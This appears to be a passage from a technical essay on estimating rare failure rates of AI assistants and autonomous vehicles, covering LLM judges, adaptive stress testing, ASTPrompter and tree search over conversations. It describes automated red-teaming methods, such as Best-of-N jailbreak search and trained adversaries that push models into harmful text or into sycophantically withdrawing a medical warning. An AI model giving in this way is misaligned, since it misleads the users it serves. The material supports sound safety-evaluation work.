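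Reviewers can use their time better by reading suspicious conversations more often than others, as long as the tester knows each conversation's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a two-stage design of this kind. Dobi and colleagues choose which content to label partly by a separate risk score, which made violations 6 to 11 times more common in their samples. For the medical assistant, reviewers could read all of the roughly 100 conversations per million in which a warned user keeps objecting. That would catch every failure of that type, but none that arise in other ways. Even samples with extra suspicious cases can contain too few failures. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark but struggled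 to collect 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of sensitivity remained imprecise.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used two-stage judging on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health assistant. Several of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. The judge flagged 800 conversations. A separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, so clinicians read the other 344 and found three failures, all involving self-harm.

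Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. Six contained signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Because there were six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity is wide, from 54% to 100%. None of the 600 was a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations.

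Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower figure of about 5.5 failures, which they get by dividing the three known failures by the lowest plausible sensitivity. This assumes that the judge recognises risk equally well whether or not Ash responded properly. Indirect language could cause both Ash and the judge to miss the risk. One user referred to self-harm with private symbols and colours, and the safety classifier did not react. The 0.5% bound does not need that assumption, but it does rely on the clinicians' judgement.

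Human reviewers miss failures too. When two people independently labelled 80 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

### How a search selects the judge's mistakes

Unlike the conversations discussed so far, those found by a search for failures are selected using the judge's scores. The search tries many conversations and keeps those with the worst scores, often using graded scores to decide what to try next. This also selects conversations that the judge gets wrong. Suppose an assistant never fails and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%. After 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that the judge has flagged at least one, and after 10,000 attempts at least one false flag is almost certain. A search that learns from the judge's scores can make this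 problem worse, because it may learn to produce text that the judge wrongly flags.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this effect with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people label outputs that an automatic judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged outputs were harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved it from the most successful attack to the least successful.

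Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of outputs that had already triggered one judge. Such outputs are harder than average to judge, but they are the ones that a search returns. The result does not cover failures that the first judge missed. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

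Repeated sampling can have the same effect without any search. Angell and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if an automatic judge flagged it, and they found at least one such reply from Llama-3.1-8B for 74.0% of requests. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. The judge's actual false positive rate was probably lower, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged reply from another model, Olmo-3-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation.

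A search for vehicle collisions avoids this problem, because the simulator detects each collision exactly. Vehicle teams disagree about which collisions should count against the driving software. Some would record a failure when another driver hits a stationary car, for example, and others would not. But once a team has written its rule in terms of positions and speeds, a program can apply it to every simulated collision without error.

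Some language-model failures allow equally exact checks. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that completes a line of code comparing two secret values. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison whose running time could leak information, and a code-analysis program detects such failures. The researchers could therefore estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000 without a fallible judge. A similar check would work for the medical assistant if it had to record each warning in a database and could withdraw one only by deleting the entry. The check would still miss an assistant that left the entry in place but told the user not to worry about the warning.

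## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

A search that follows only the judge's scores can find conversations that no patient would ever have. Adaptive stress testing tries to avoid this by also scoring how probable each disturbance is. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and applies it to software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Lee and colleagues point out that there is almost always some way to make a system fail. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, but a collision that nobody could avoid reveals little about the driving software.

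### The objective and the reward

Call the situation at step t sₜ and the disturbance at that step xₜ. Adaptive stress testing looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

among all sequences that end in a failure. Lee and colleagues solve this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make the choices that earn the highest total reward. The program acts as an adversary: at each step it picks a disturbance, and the simulator returns a reward. The reward has three parts.

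| When | Reward | Aircraft | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) | Log-probability of the pilots' manoeuvres | Log-probability of the user's message |
| End, with a failure | A fixed bonus, R | Near-collision | Withdrawn warning |
| End, without a failure | −d, the miss distance | Closest distance between the aircraft | How far the assistant stayed from withdrawing the warning, on the judge's scale |

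Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks conversations in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Suppose the simulated patient chooses among a few kinds of message, and two conversations of three messages each end in a withdrawn warning. In the first, the messages have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.001. In the second, they have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, which multiply to 0.00025. The natural logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first and −8.3 for the second, so the first ranks higher by both measures. Both conversations earn the same bonus, so it doesn't affect their order.

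The bonus R must be large enough. A conversation in which the patient accepts the warning might have a log-probability of −2. If R plus the miss distance were less than 4.9, that harmless conversation would get a higher reward than either failure. Real text needs a much larger bonus. At UserLM-8b's perplexity of 7.4, each token adds about −2 to the log-probability, so ten messages of 50 tokens total about −1,000, and two conversations can easily differ by hundreds.

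The adversary needs the miss distance to tell which of the conversations where the warning stands came closer to failure. A graded judge scores a reply that plays down the interaction as closer to failure than one that repeats the warning, so the adversary can learn to build on such replies. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the smallest distance at any point in the encounter. The equivalent for the assistant is the score of its worst reply in the conversation, since a later return to the warning doesn't cancel a failure.

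Adaptive stress testing doesn't transfer directly to language models because their replies are random, whereas in the aircraft simulator the chosen disturbances determine everything that follows. A reward based only on the user's messages could select a conversation in which those messages are plausible but the assistant gives in only once in a million attempts. Adding the log-probability of each reply would make the total equal the log-probability of the whole conversation. A tester who cannot see those probabilities can at least resample the reply many times to estimate how often the failure occurs.

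### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the manoeuvres that pilots made of their own accord, with probabilities taken from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds.

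The researchers could not see the internal state of the software, so the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing manoeuvres. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there. The search was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the subject of the next section.

The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, direct sampling found none. The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found a failure, not the probability of failure. In separate simulations of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000.

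The search was valuable for the individual failures it found. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot who then climbed started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and followed the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem, which can arise because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and was working on it.

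Some failures were less likely than their scores suggested. Several depended on a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which makes this mistake rarer, but the simulator didn't include that alert. A user model can also omit something that makes a failure less likely. If the medical assistant's app shows a pharmacist's leaflet beside each warning and the user model doesn't account for it, the search will overestimate the likelihood of conversations in which the patient keeps objecting.

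When a search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed one.

### Failures that an older version avoids

A developer who updates an assistant wants to know whether the update has introduced new failures. Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing searches for cases in which a new system fails and an older one does not. It runs two simulators in parallel, one for each system, with the same random seeds, so they produce the same disturbances until the two systems act differently. After that, the simulations can diverge.

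The adversary's reward rises by R if the new system fails and falls by the miss distance if it doesn't. The signs are reversed for the old system, so a failure lowers the reward by R and a safe ending raises it by the miss distance. The log-probabilities from both simulators are also added to the reward, so the search still favors likely events.

The researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, or 27,000 in all. With ACAS X as the system under test, only 28 paths contained a near-collision, and they came from 10 starting positions. When the researchers swapped the systems and tested TCAS, they found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting positions. Direct sampling also shows ACAS X to be safer. But neither 39 to 28 nor 22 to 10 is a ratio of failure probabilities, because both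 depend on which paths the search tried.

For the medical assistant, the old and new versions would face the same simulated patient, whose messages would start to differ once the versions' replies diverged. Random replies also complicate this comparison. If both versions give in to a certain objection 10% of the time, then in 9% of paired runs the new version will give in and the old one will not, just by chance, and a search will find those runs. The developer should rerun each case many times with both versions before attributing the failure to the update.

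### ASTPrompter: stress testing language models

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models in *ASTPrompter*. They tested the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama, which are small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Base models continue a text and have no training as assistants, so the results don't carry over directly to the assistants people use in 2026.

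Each test begins with a harmless Reddit conversation. The adversary, which is itself a language model, adds a passage, and the model under test continues the text. In the final evaluation this happens three times. The reward for each passage is

α × J(reply) + ζ × J(passage and reply) + γ × log p(passage | text so far) / length of passage

where J is the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, that a text is unsafe. The second term catches a passage and reply that are unsafe only in combination. The probability p comes from the model under test, and α, ζ and γ are weights.

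To train the adversary, Hardy and colleagues have it write two passages for the same context, let the model under test continue each one, and rank the two results by reward. Each result then becomes the context for two more passages, so the conversations branch like a tree. The training method, Identity Preference Optimization, makes the adversary more likely to write the better passage y⁺ and less likely to write the worse one y⁻. It minimises

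(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log( π(y⁺) / π(y⁻) ) − log( π₀(y⁺) / π₀(y⁻) ).

Here π is the adversary's current probability for a passage, π₀ is its probability before training, and β is a constant. The adversary's preference should therefore grow by a fixed amount and then stop, which helps keep its writing fluent. After each round of training, the adversary writes new pairs, so it learns from how the model responds to its latest tactics.

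The table shows the results against Llama-3.1 8B. Log perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means more probable text.

| Source of the added passages | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe replies | Unsafe passage and reply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to cause toxic text | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
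| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained adversary | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe replies about five times as often as the best alternative, the fine-tuned model. According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter's passages were also 2.1 times more likely, but that figure matches the per-token comparison with AdvPrompter, not with the fine-tuned model, whose passages were slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. ASTPrompter's log perplexity was 0.6 higher than the untrained model's. Hardy and colleagues consider this difference small, but over a 20-token passage it makes the text about 160,000 times less probable.

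Some of the successes may be mistakes by Llama Guard, which served as the judge in both training and evaluation. The others are not always failures of the model under test, because the reward is based on the combined text, so the adversary is also rewarded for writing unsafe passages itself. For the medical assistant, this would be like recording a failure because the patient wrote something dangerous.

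When Hardy and colleagues tried each adversary on all four models, the results depended much more on the adversary than on the model under test. Replies to the adversary built from Mistral had average unsafe scores between 0.66 and 0.76 across the four models, while replies to the one built from TinyLlama averaged between 0.06 and 0.07. Base models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so a passage that steers towards an unsafe subject may draw unsafe replies from almost any of them. All the results come from a single random seed.

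The failures were also useful as training data. After Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid text like the adversary's, the average unsafe score of its replies to one adversary fell from 0.160 to 0.076.

### What happens when the likelihood term changes

ASTPrompter divides each passage's log-probability by its length. This removes the advantage of very short passages, but the total reward no longer ranks whole trajectories by probability. For example, a 10-token message with an average log-probability of −3 per token scores lower on the length-normalised term than a 40-token message with an average of −2. Their full log-probabilities are −30 and −80, so the shorter message is about 5 × 10²¹ times more probable.

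ASTPrompter also has no overriding bonus for failure. It adds judge scores and likelihood, so a very plausible passage with a safe reply can score higher than a less plausible one that causes a failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes both designs. One compares probabilities only among failures. The other, which may be easier to optimise, combines safety and probability using a weight that the tester chooses. Hardy and colleagues varied that weight and found that adversaries with less incentive to write probable text caused more unsafe replies, but their text was less plausible.

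Vehicle studies sometimes change the likelihood term too. In Koren and colleagues' pedestrian example, the reward subtracts the Mahalanobis distance of each disturbance, roughly its number of standard deviations from the average. For normally distributed noise, the log-probability falls with the square of that distance. Two disturbances of two standard deviations each are more probable than one of three and one of zero, because the squares add up to 8 instead of 9. But the unsquared distances add up to 4 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so the less probable pair receives the smaller penalty.

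A newer search method for language models measures the probability of the replies instead. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) tested four small instruction-tuned models, released between 2024 and 2026, in three-turn conversations. The method revises the simulated user's strategy after each round and steers the tested model's word choice towards the behaviour of interest, while excluding words that the unsteered model would almost never choose. For one harmful behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, the judge's average score was 51% with repeated ordinary sampling and 100% with this method, and the replies' average probability per token was no lower.

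An average probability per token can make an exact reply seem far more likely than it is. With ordinary sampling, the geometric mean was 27.5% per token, and a 100-token reply at that average has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The probability of a dialogue trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the adversary's messages and the model's replies. ASTPrompter's likelihood term covers only the adversary's messages, and Skapars and Manino's measure covers only the model's replies.

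Some work called adaptive stress testing leaves out likelihood, which makes the search falsification. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts of language models that drive a simulated car, for example by hiding a sensor reading or reordering the details. Their reward measures how much more inconsistent or dangerous each change makes the model's decisions. It treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely, although they note that testers could add a penalty for unlikely faults.

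### A commercial truck in 2026

Until recently, researchers had applied adaptive stress testing for driving mostly to simple academic software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied it to a commercial self-driving truck system. Torc Robotics supported the study, and Torc researchers co-wrote it. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers assumed a distribution that represents the largest errors a sensor should have under its specification, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors.

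The study compared three methods. Direct sampling drew errors from the assumed distribution. Adaptive stress testing trained an adversary to choose the errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly generated sequences of errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trained a generative model on those sequences.

| Method | Simulations in the evaluation | Collisions | Mean log-probability |
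|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not reported |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both searches had already used 1,000 simulations for training. In the evaluation, adaptive stress testing produced collisions for about 2 cents of computing time each, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. The trained adversary also caused a collision in all 200 simulations in which the researchers moved the cut-in point by five metres.

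Adaptive stress testing is meant to find likely failures, but it did worse at this than the diffusion method, with a mean log-probability about 1,380 lower. Part of this gap may come from differences in how long the simulations lasted. Warner and colleagues warn of a similar problem in comparisons with direct sampling. A direct simulation without a collision adds up log-probabilities until the end of the run, while the totals for the other two methods stop at the collision. They still describe the diffusion method's failures as about as likely as the directly sampled runs, but the totals alone cannot support that comparison.

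In short training runs, raising the penalty for ending without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96%, but the mean log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The adversary also added unnecessary errors. To cause a collision, it had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, but it often shifted it to the right first.

Koren and colleagues' upper bound on the likelihood of other failures holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can stop at a local maximum instead. In the truck study, a different method found failures that appear to be much more likely than those the search found.

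### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing converged on one general pattern of failure, with three variants. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a common drawback of falsification methods. Once the adversary has learned one reliable way to cause a collision, it has little incentive to search for another. A failure probability based on such a search may therefore leave out other patterns of failure.

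Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to find more varied failures. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and searched for 25 failures. With the standard reward, all 25 involved a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. They then gave larger rewards to failures whose paths differed more from those of earlier failures. The new set contained 15 failures caused by pedestrians, four in which the lead car braked too little and came too close to a pedestrian, and six in which the second car came too close to the first.

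The standard reward had selected failures that the car could do nothing about, so Corso, Du and colleagues changed the definition of failure in a separate experiment with one pedestrian. They used driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to judge whether the car was responding properly to danger at each moment. A collision counted only if the share of time the car behaved improperly was above a chosen threshold, and this share also replaced the miss distance in the reward. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the standard reward, but it had behaved improperly in every collision found with the new one, and in most of those for more than a quarter of the time.

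The medical assistant needs a similar rule. The patient may most easily get it to withdraw a warning by mentioning that they stopped taking one of the medicines last month. That message is quite probable, and the assistant would be correct to withdraw the warning in response. A search for the most likely failure would return such conversations first unless the judge excludes cases where new information justifies the change.

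Variety among failures is harder to define for text than for paths on a road. A tester could reward the adversary for conversations that differ in meaning from earlier ones, but a conversation on a new topic may still exploit the same weakness. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour, using repeated rounds designed to find different strategies. In their tests, the resulting prompts caused hallucinations 85% of the time.

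A more varied set of failures still doesn't show how common each type is. The counts of 15, four and six failures at the crossing reflect the reward for finding different failures as well as the failures' probabilities. *CART* (2026), which tests language models with an adaptive search, similarly warns that the share of its tests devoted to a type of failure shows how the search allocated its tests and does not estimate how common that type is in the real world.

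### One likely failure among 10⁵⁵ others

Suppose the medical assistant fails in 10⁵⁵ conversations, each with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, and in one more with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The first group has a total probability of 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The single conversation adds almost nothing to that total, but a perfect search for the most likely failure would return it because it is ten billion times more probable than any of the others.

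If the developer blocked only that conversation, the failure rate would barely change. A second assistant that failed only in that conversation would have a failure probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, but the search would return the same result for both. The result becomes useful when the developer can identify a cause that many other failures share, such as a tendency to defer to users who say they are nurses. Even then, the developer doesn't know how much of the 0.00001 failure rate that cause explains.

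The most likely failure can be more informative for vehicles than for AI conversations. If a sequence of sensor errors causes a collision, a slightly different sequence often will too, so an engineer can explore similar sequences and judge how large the failure region is. Text is less regular, and Angell and colleagues showed by rewording requests that even a close paraphrase may have a very different failure probability.

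## Monte Carlo tree search over conversation turns

Adaptive stress testing defines a reward but doesn't specify how to find conversations that score highly. Hardy and colleagues trained an adversary. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which programs for board games such as Go also use to choose moves. The search keeps a tree of everything it has tried and uses the rewards so far to decide which branch to continue, so it doesn't need to train a model.

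### One iteration, step by step

In a conversation tree, each node is a conversation up to some point, and each branch adds a user message and the assistant's reply. For example, the search might have passed 20 times through the node where the medical assistant has just given its warning, and tried three user messages there. For simplicity, the reward here is only the judge's final score, which ranges from 0 if the warning stands to 1 if the assistant withdraws it.

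Selection comes first. The search picks the message with the highest value of

Q + c × √( log N / n ),

where Q is the message's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has chosen this message, and c is a constant. This is the upper-confidence rule. The second term is a bonus for messages that the search has rarely tried. The table uses c = 0.3.

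| User message | Visits (n) | Average reward (Q) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how serious the interaction is | 12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Says a nurse approved both medicines | 6 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Thanks the assistant | 2 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The search chooses the message about the nurse, although the question about seriousness has a higher average. If it keeps choosing those two, the bonus for thanking the assistant will slowly grow until the search tries thanking it again.

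These averages mean little unless the search returns to the same messages several times. Users could write an almost unlimited number of messages, so a search that drew a new one at every visit would never gather enough results to identify the promising ones. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new message only while the node has fewer than k × N^α of them, where N is the number of visits to the node. With k = 1 and α = 1/3, the search adds a fourth message at the 28th visit and a fifth at the 65th. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allow about 320 branches after 2,000 visits, or about six visits per branch.

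The search repeats the selection at each turn until it reaches a conversation that isn't yet in the tree, then adds it as a new node, a step called expansion. A rollout finishes the conversation without guidance, with the user model writing the remaining messages and the assistant answering them until the assistant fails or the tenth turn ends. After the rollout, the search includes the reward in the average for every message it chose on the way down. If the rollout scored 0.9, the message about the nurse would now have seven visits and an average of 0.34.

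With the full stress-testing reward, which adds log-probabilities and a miss distance, the values cover a much wider range, so c has to be larger. Lee and colleagues set it to 100. They also recorded the best path separately, because it often occurs during a rollout and the tree doesn't store individual rollouts.

### Returning to an earlier turn

The search has to return to the same node many times. The aircraft software's internal state was hidden, so Lee and colleagues identified each node by the list of random seeds that led to it. To return to a node, the search restarted the encounter and replayed the list. This works only if every random event in the simulator depends on those seeds.

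A tester who runs an open-weight model may be able to control its random choices in the same way. A hosted model will often give different replies when sent the same messages again, but the transcript usually contains everything needed to continue a conversation. The tester can therefore store the transcript up to each node, including the model's replies, and send it again when the search returns to that node. If the assistant has changed something outside the transcript, such as a patient's record, the tester has to restore that too.

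Storing only one reply per message can also distort the search. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023), which uses tree search to plan what a system should say next, notes that a slightly improbable reply can skew everything the search builds on it. Its method therefore allows different replies to the same message, reusing some from storage and generating others.

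Chakraborty and colleagues, who tested language models as drivers, sampled five replies at each new node and reused them on every later visit, so the search behaved as if the model were deterministic. Five replies are enough to show a strong tendency, but they can miss a weak one. If the medical assistant gives in to a certain message 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that it gives in in none of the five replies, and the search will treat that message as safe while it uses the stored replies. Double progressive widening adds a second widening cap, on the number of replies per message, so that the search collects more replies at the nodes it visits most.

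### Tree search and a trained adversary at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In three scenarios, a simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing while each method controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. A reward closer to zero means a more probable collision.

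| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, trained network | Reward, tree search | Tree search reward without sensor noise | Reward, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

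The trained network found a more probable collision in each of the three scenarios. In the second, the collision required almost no unusual behaviour, because the driving software ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

The difference in computation is less clear. The paper reports that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. The tree search figures are also the average number of steps one run took to find a collision, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the results. A single run took about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Counting one run, tree search needed far fewer steps than the network in the second scenario, but 6 times as many in the first and 16 times as many in the third.

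Much of the difference in reward comes from how tree search used seeds. One seed determined all the disturbances at a time step, so the search could not keep a useful pedestrian movement while removing the sensor noise that came with it. With two pedestrians, it could not change one person's movement without changing the other's. The network could adjust each disturbance separately, and it had access to the positions and speeds in the simulator, which the tree search did not.

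A conversation search that draws whole messages from a user model has the same weakness. A message may contain both an effective objection and a sentence about the weather, and the search must keep or reject them together. The extra sentence lowers the message's probability even if it has no effect on the assistant. A trained adversary can learn to leave out such sentences.

### Tree searches on language models

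Four recent studies looked for failures in language models, three with tree search and one with reinforcement learning. None modeled how probable the inputs would be in ordinary use.

In the driving study, Chakraborty and colleagues froze a simulated road scene and used the search to change the prompt one step at a time. The nine possible changes gave 240 combinations, few enough to search in full, and they compared full searches with partial searches that covered about 60 combinations. They counted how often a model chose more than two different actions in its five replies to a prompt. This happened at 45% to 46% of the combinations visited in the full searches and 41% to 47% in the partial searches. They conclude that a partial search characterises the models about as well as a full one. But a random quarter of the combinations would be expected to show the same share, so these percentages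 are not evidence that the search found the worst prompts first.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches over single questions with known correct answers. Each node is a question, and each branch leads to a new question that another language model writes. One part of the search looks for new topics, while another makes small changes to questions on a topic where the tested model has already failed. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the tested model's answers with the correct ones. The upper-confidence rule uses the tested model's error rate on the new questions below a node in place of a stress-testing reward.

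Across five benchmarks, the 12 tested models answered between 31% and 90% of the generated questions incorrectly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. The search also found a wider range of failures in four models, with 10 to 19 groups of similar failures compared with two to six from the original benchmarks. The error rates depend on the question generator as well as the model, because the search starts from questions the model has already failed and then concentrates on the branches where the model fails most.

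The tree search closest to the medical example is in *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It searches over multi-turn conversations containing text and images to generate harmful examples for training a safety filter. At each expansion, an attacker model given the goal writes a message, the tested model replies, and an evaluator model scores all the replies so far from 1 to 5. The search then continues for a few more turns and uses the last score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward.

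Across 60 harmful goals, the search's success rate ranged from 52% with GPT-5-Mini to 100% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Like the 18 aircraft encounters out of 100, this is the share of starting points from which a search found at least one failure, so it would rise with a larger search budget. (Two of the seven reported percentages, 73.77% and 98.21%, cannot be fractions of 60, so the number of goals must have varied.) The evaluator's average score also rose over the first six turns. The paper takes this as a sign that longer conversations are riskier, but it averaged only the conversations that became unsafe, so some rise was inevitable.

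In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write the user's messages. In one task, which is very similar to the medical example, the tested model gives a correct answer, the user disputes it, and the test succeeds if the model withdraws the answer. In the other tasks, the test succeeds if the model forgets a preference the user stated earlier, or produces harmful text. With a few thousand queries, the average success rates across five models were 45% for withdrawn answers, 19% for forgotten preferences and 77% for harmful text. A fixed set of older test conversations made the four newer models withdraw an answer in at most 1.4% of cases.

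These averages use the better of two versions of the method for each tested model, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. For harmful text, the two-message version alone averaged 35%, so most of the 77% comes from single messages. For withdrawn answers, the reward used text matching, for example to detect an admission of a mistake, so a reply could count as a withdrawal if the assistant admitted to a mistake in its wording but kept its warning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 73 conversations. When they trained on only one of them, the average success rate on the full set was 30%, so the method finds weaknesses that extend beyond its training examples.

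| Study | What it searched | What it optimised | Source of the inputs | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Changes to one driving prompt | Inconsistent or dangerous decisions | Fixed list of changes | Share of visited prompts with varied decisions |
| *PROBELLM* | Single questions | Wrong answers, with a bonus for less-explored branches | Question-writing model | Share of generated questions answered wrongly |
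| *LLaVAShield* | Conversations with text and images | Evaluator's last score | Attacker model | Share of goals with at least one failure |
| *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* | One or two user messages | Success on the target behaviour | Trained adversary | Share of the adversary's tests that succeed |

The studies used different tasks, models and judges, so their percentages don't show whether tree search or trained adversaries find failures more efficiently. In the reinforcement learning study, the trained adversary tended to settle on a single pattern of attack. When the study compared one, two and three turns on one model, the adversary's success rate and its number of successes per query both fell as the turns increased. Tree search can return to an early turn and try something else, which might help with failures that take several turns to develop, but none of these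 studies tested that directly.

### Why visit counts and node values are not probabilities

Suppose the medical assistant withdraws its warning if and only if the user makes a particular kind of objection on three successive turns. Under the user model, that objection has a probability of 0.01 at each turn, so the failure probability is 0.01³, or 0.000001.

A tree search that discovers this path may spend 60% of its visits there. After 10,000 iterations, 6,000 of the simulated conversations would have failed, and the average reward at the top of the tree would be about 0.6. Both the 60% failure rate and the average reward would overstate the one-in-a-million failure probability by a factor of 600,000. Changing the search settings would also change both numbers but not the failure probability. More iterations would push them towards 100%, and a larger exploration constant would lower them.

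Values further down the tree have the same problem. After two of the objections, the true chance of failure is 0.01. The first rollout from that node fails with this probability, because the user model writes the third message. On later visits, the search chooses the third message according to past rewards, so the node's average rises towards 1. *PROBELLM* describes its node value as an approximate probability that the next generated question will cause a failure. That description isn't quite right for nodes near the top, because their averages include all the questions below them and the search adds more questions where failures are common.

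A low visit count doesn't show that a branch is safe. Suppose 30% of users ask a polite follow-up question, and the assistant withdraws the warning in one in 1,000 of those conversations. The search would probably find no failure in its first few visits and move to other branches. Yet the probability of reaching a failure through this branch would be 0.0003, 300 times that of the path where the search spent most of its time.

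Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each near-collision they found, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This density comes from the model of pilot behaviour, not from the search. They treat it as a relative measure of how likely one encounter is. It doesn't give the total probability of near-collisions.

### Freezing the search and drawing new conversations

A tester can still use the search results to estimate the failure probability. The tester first stops the search and turns its results into a fixed policy, a rule that gives the probability of each kind of message at each turn. In the example, the policy assigns probability 0.8 to the critical objection at each of the three turns and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other messages.

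The tester then draws new conversations from this policy. The chance that one of them fails is 0.8³, or 0.512. Under the user model it is 0.000001, so each failure receives an importance weight of

0.000001 / 0.512 ≈ 0.00000195,

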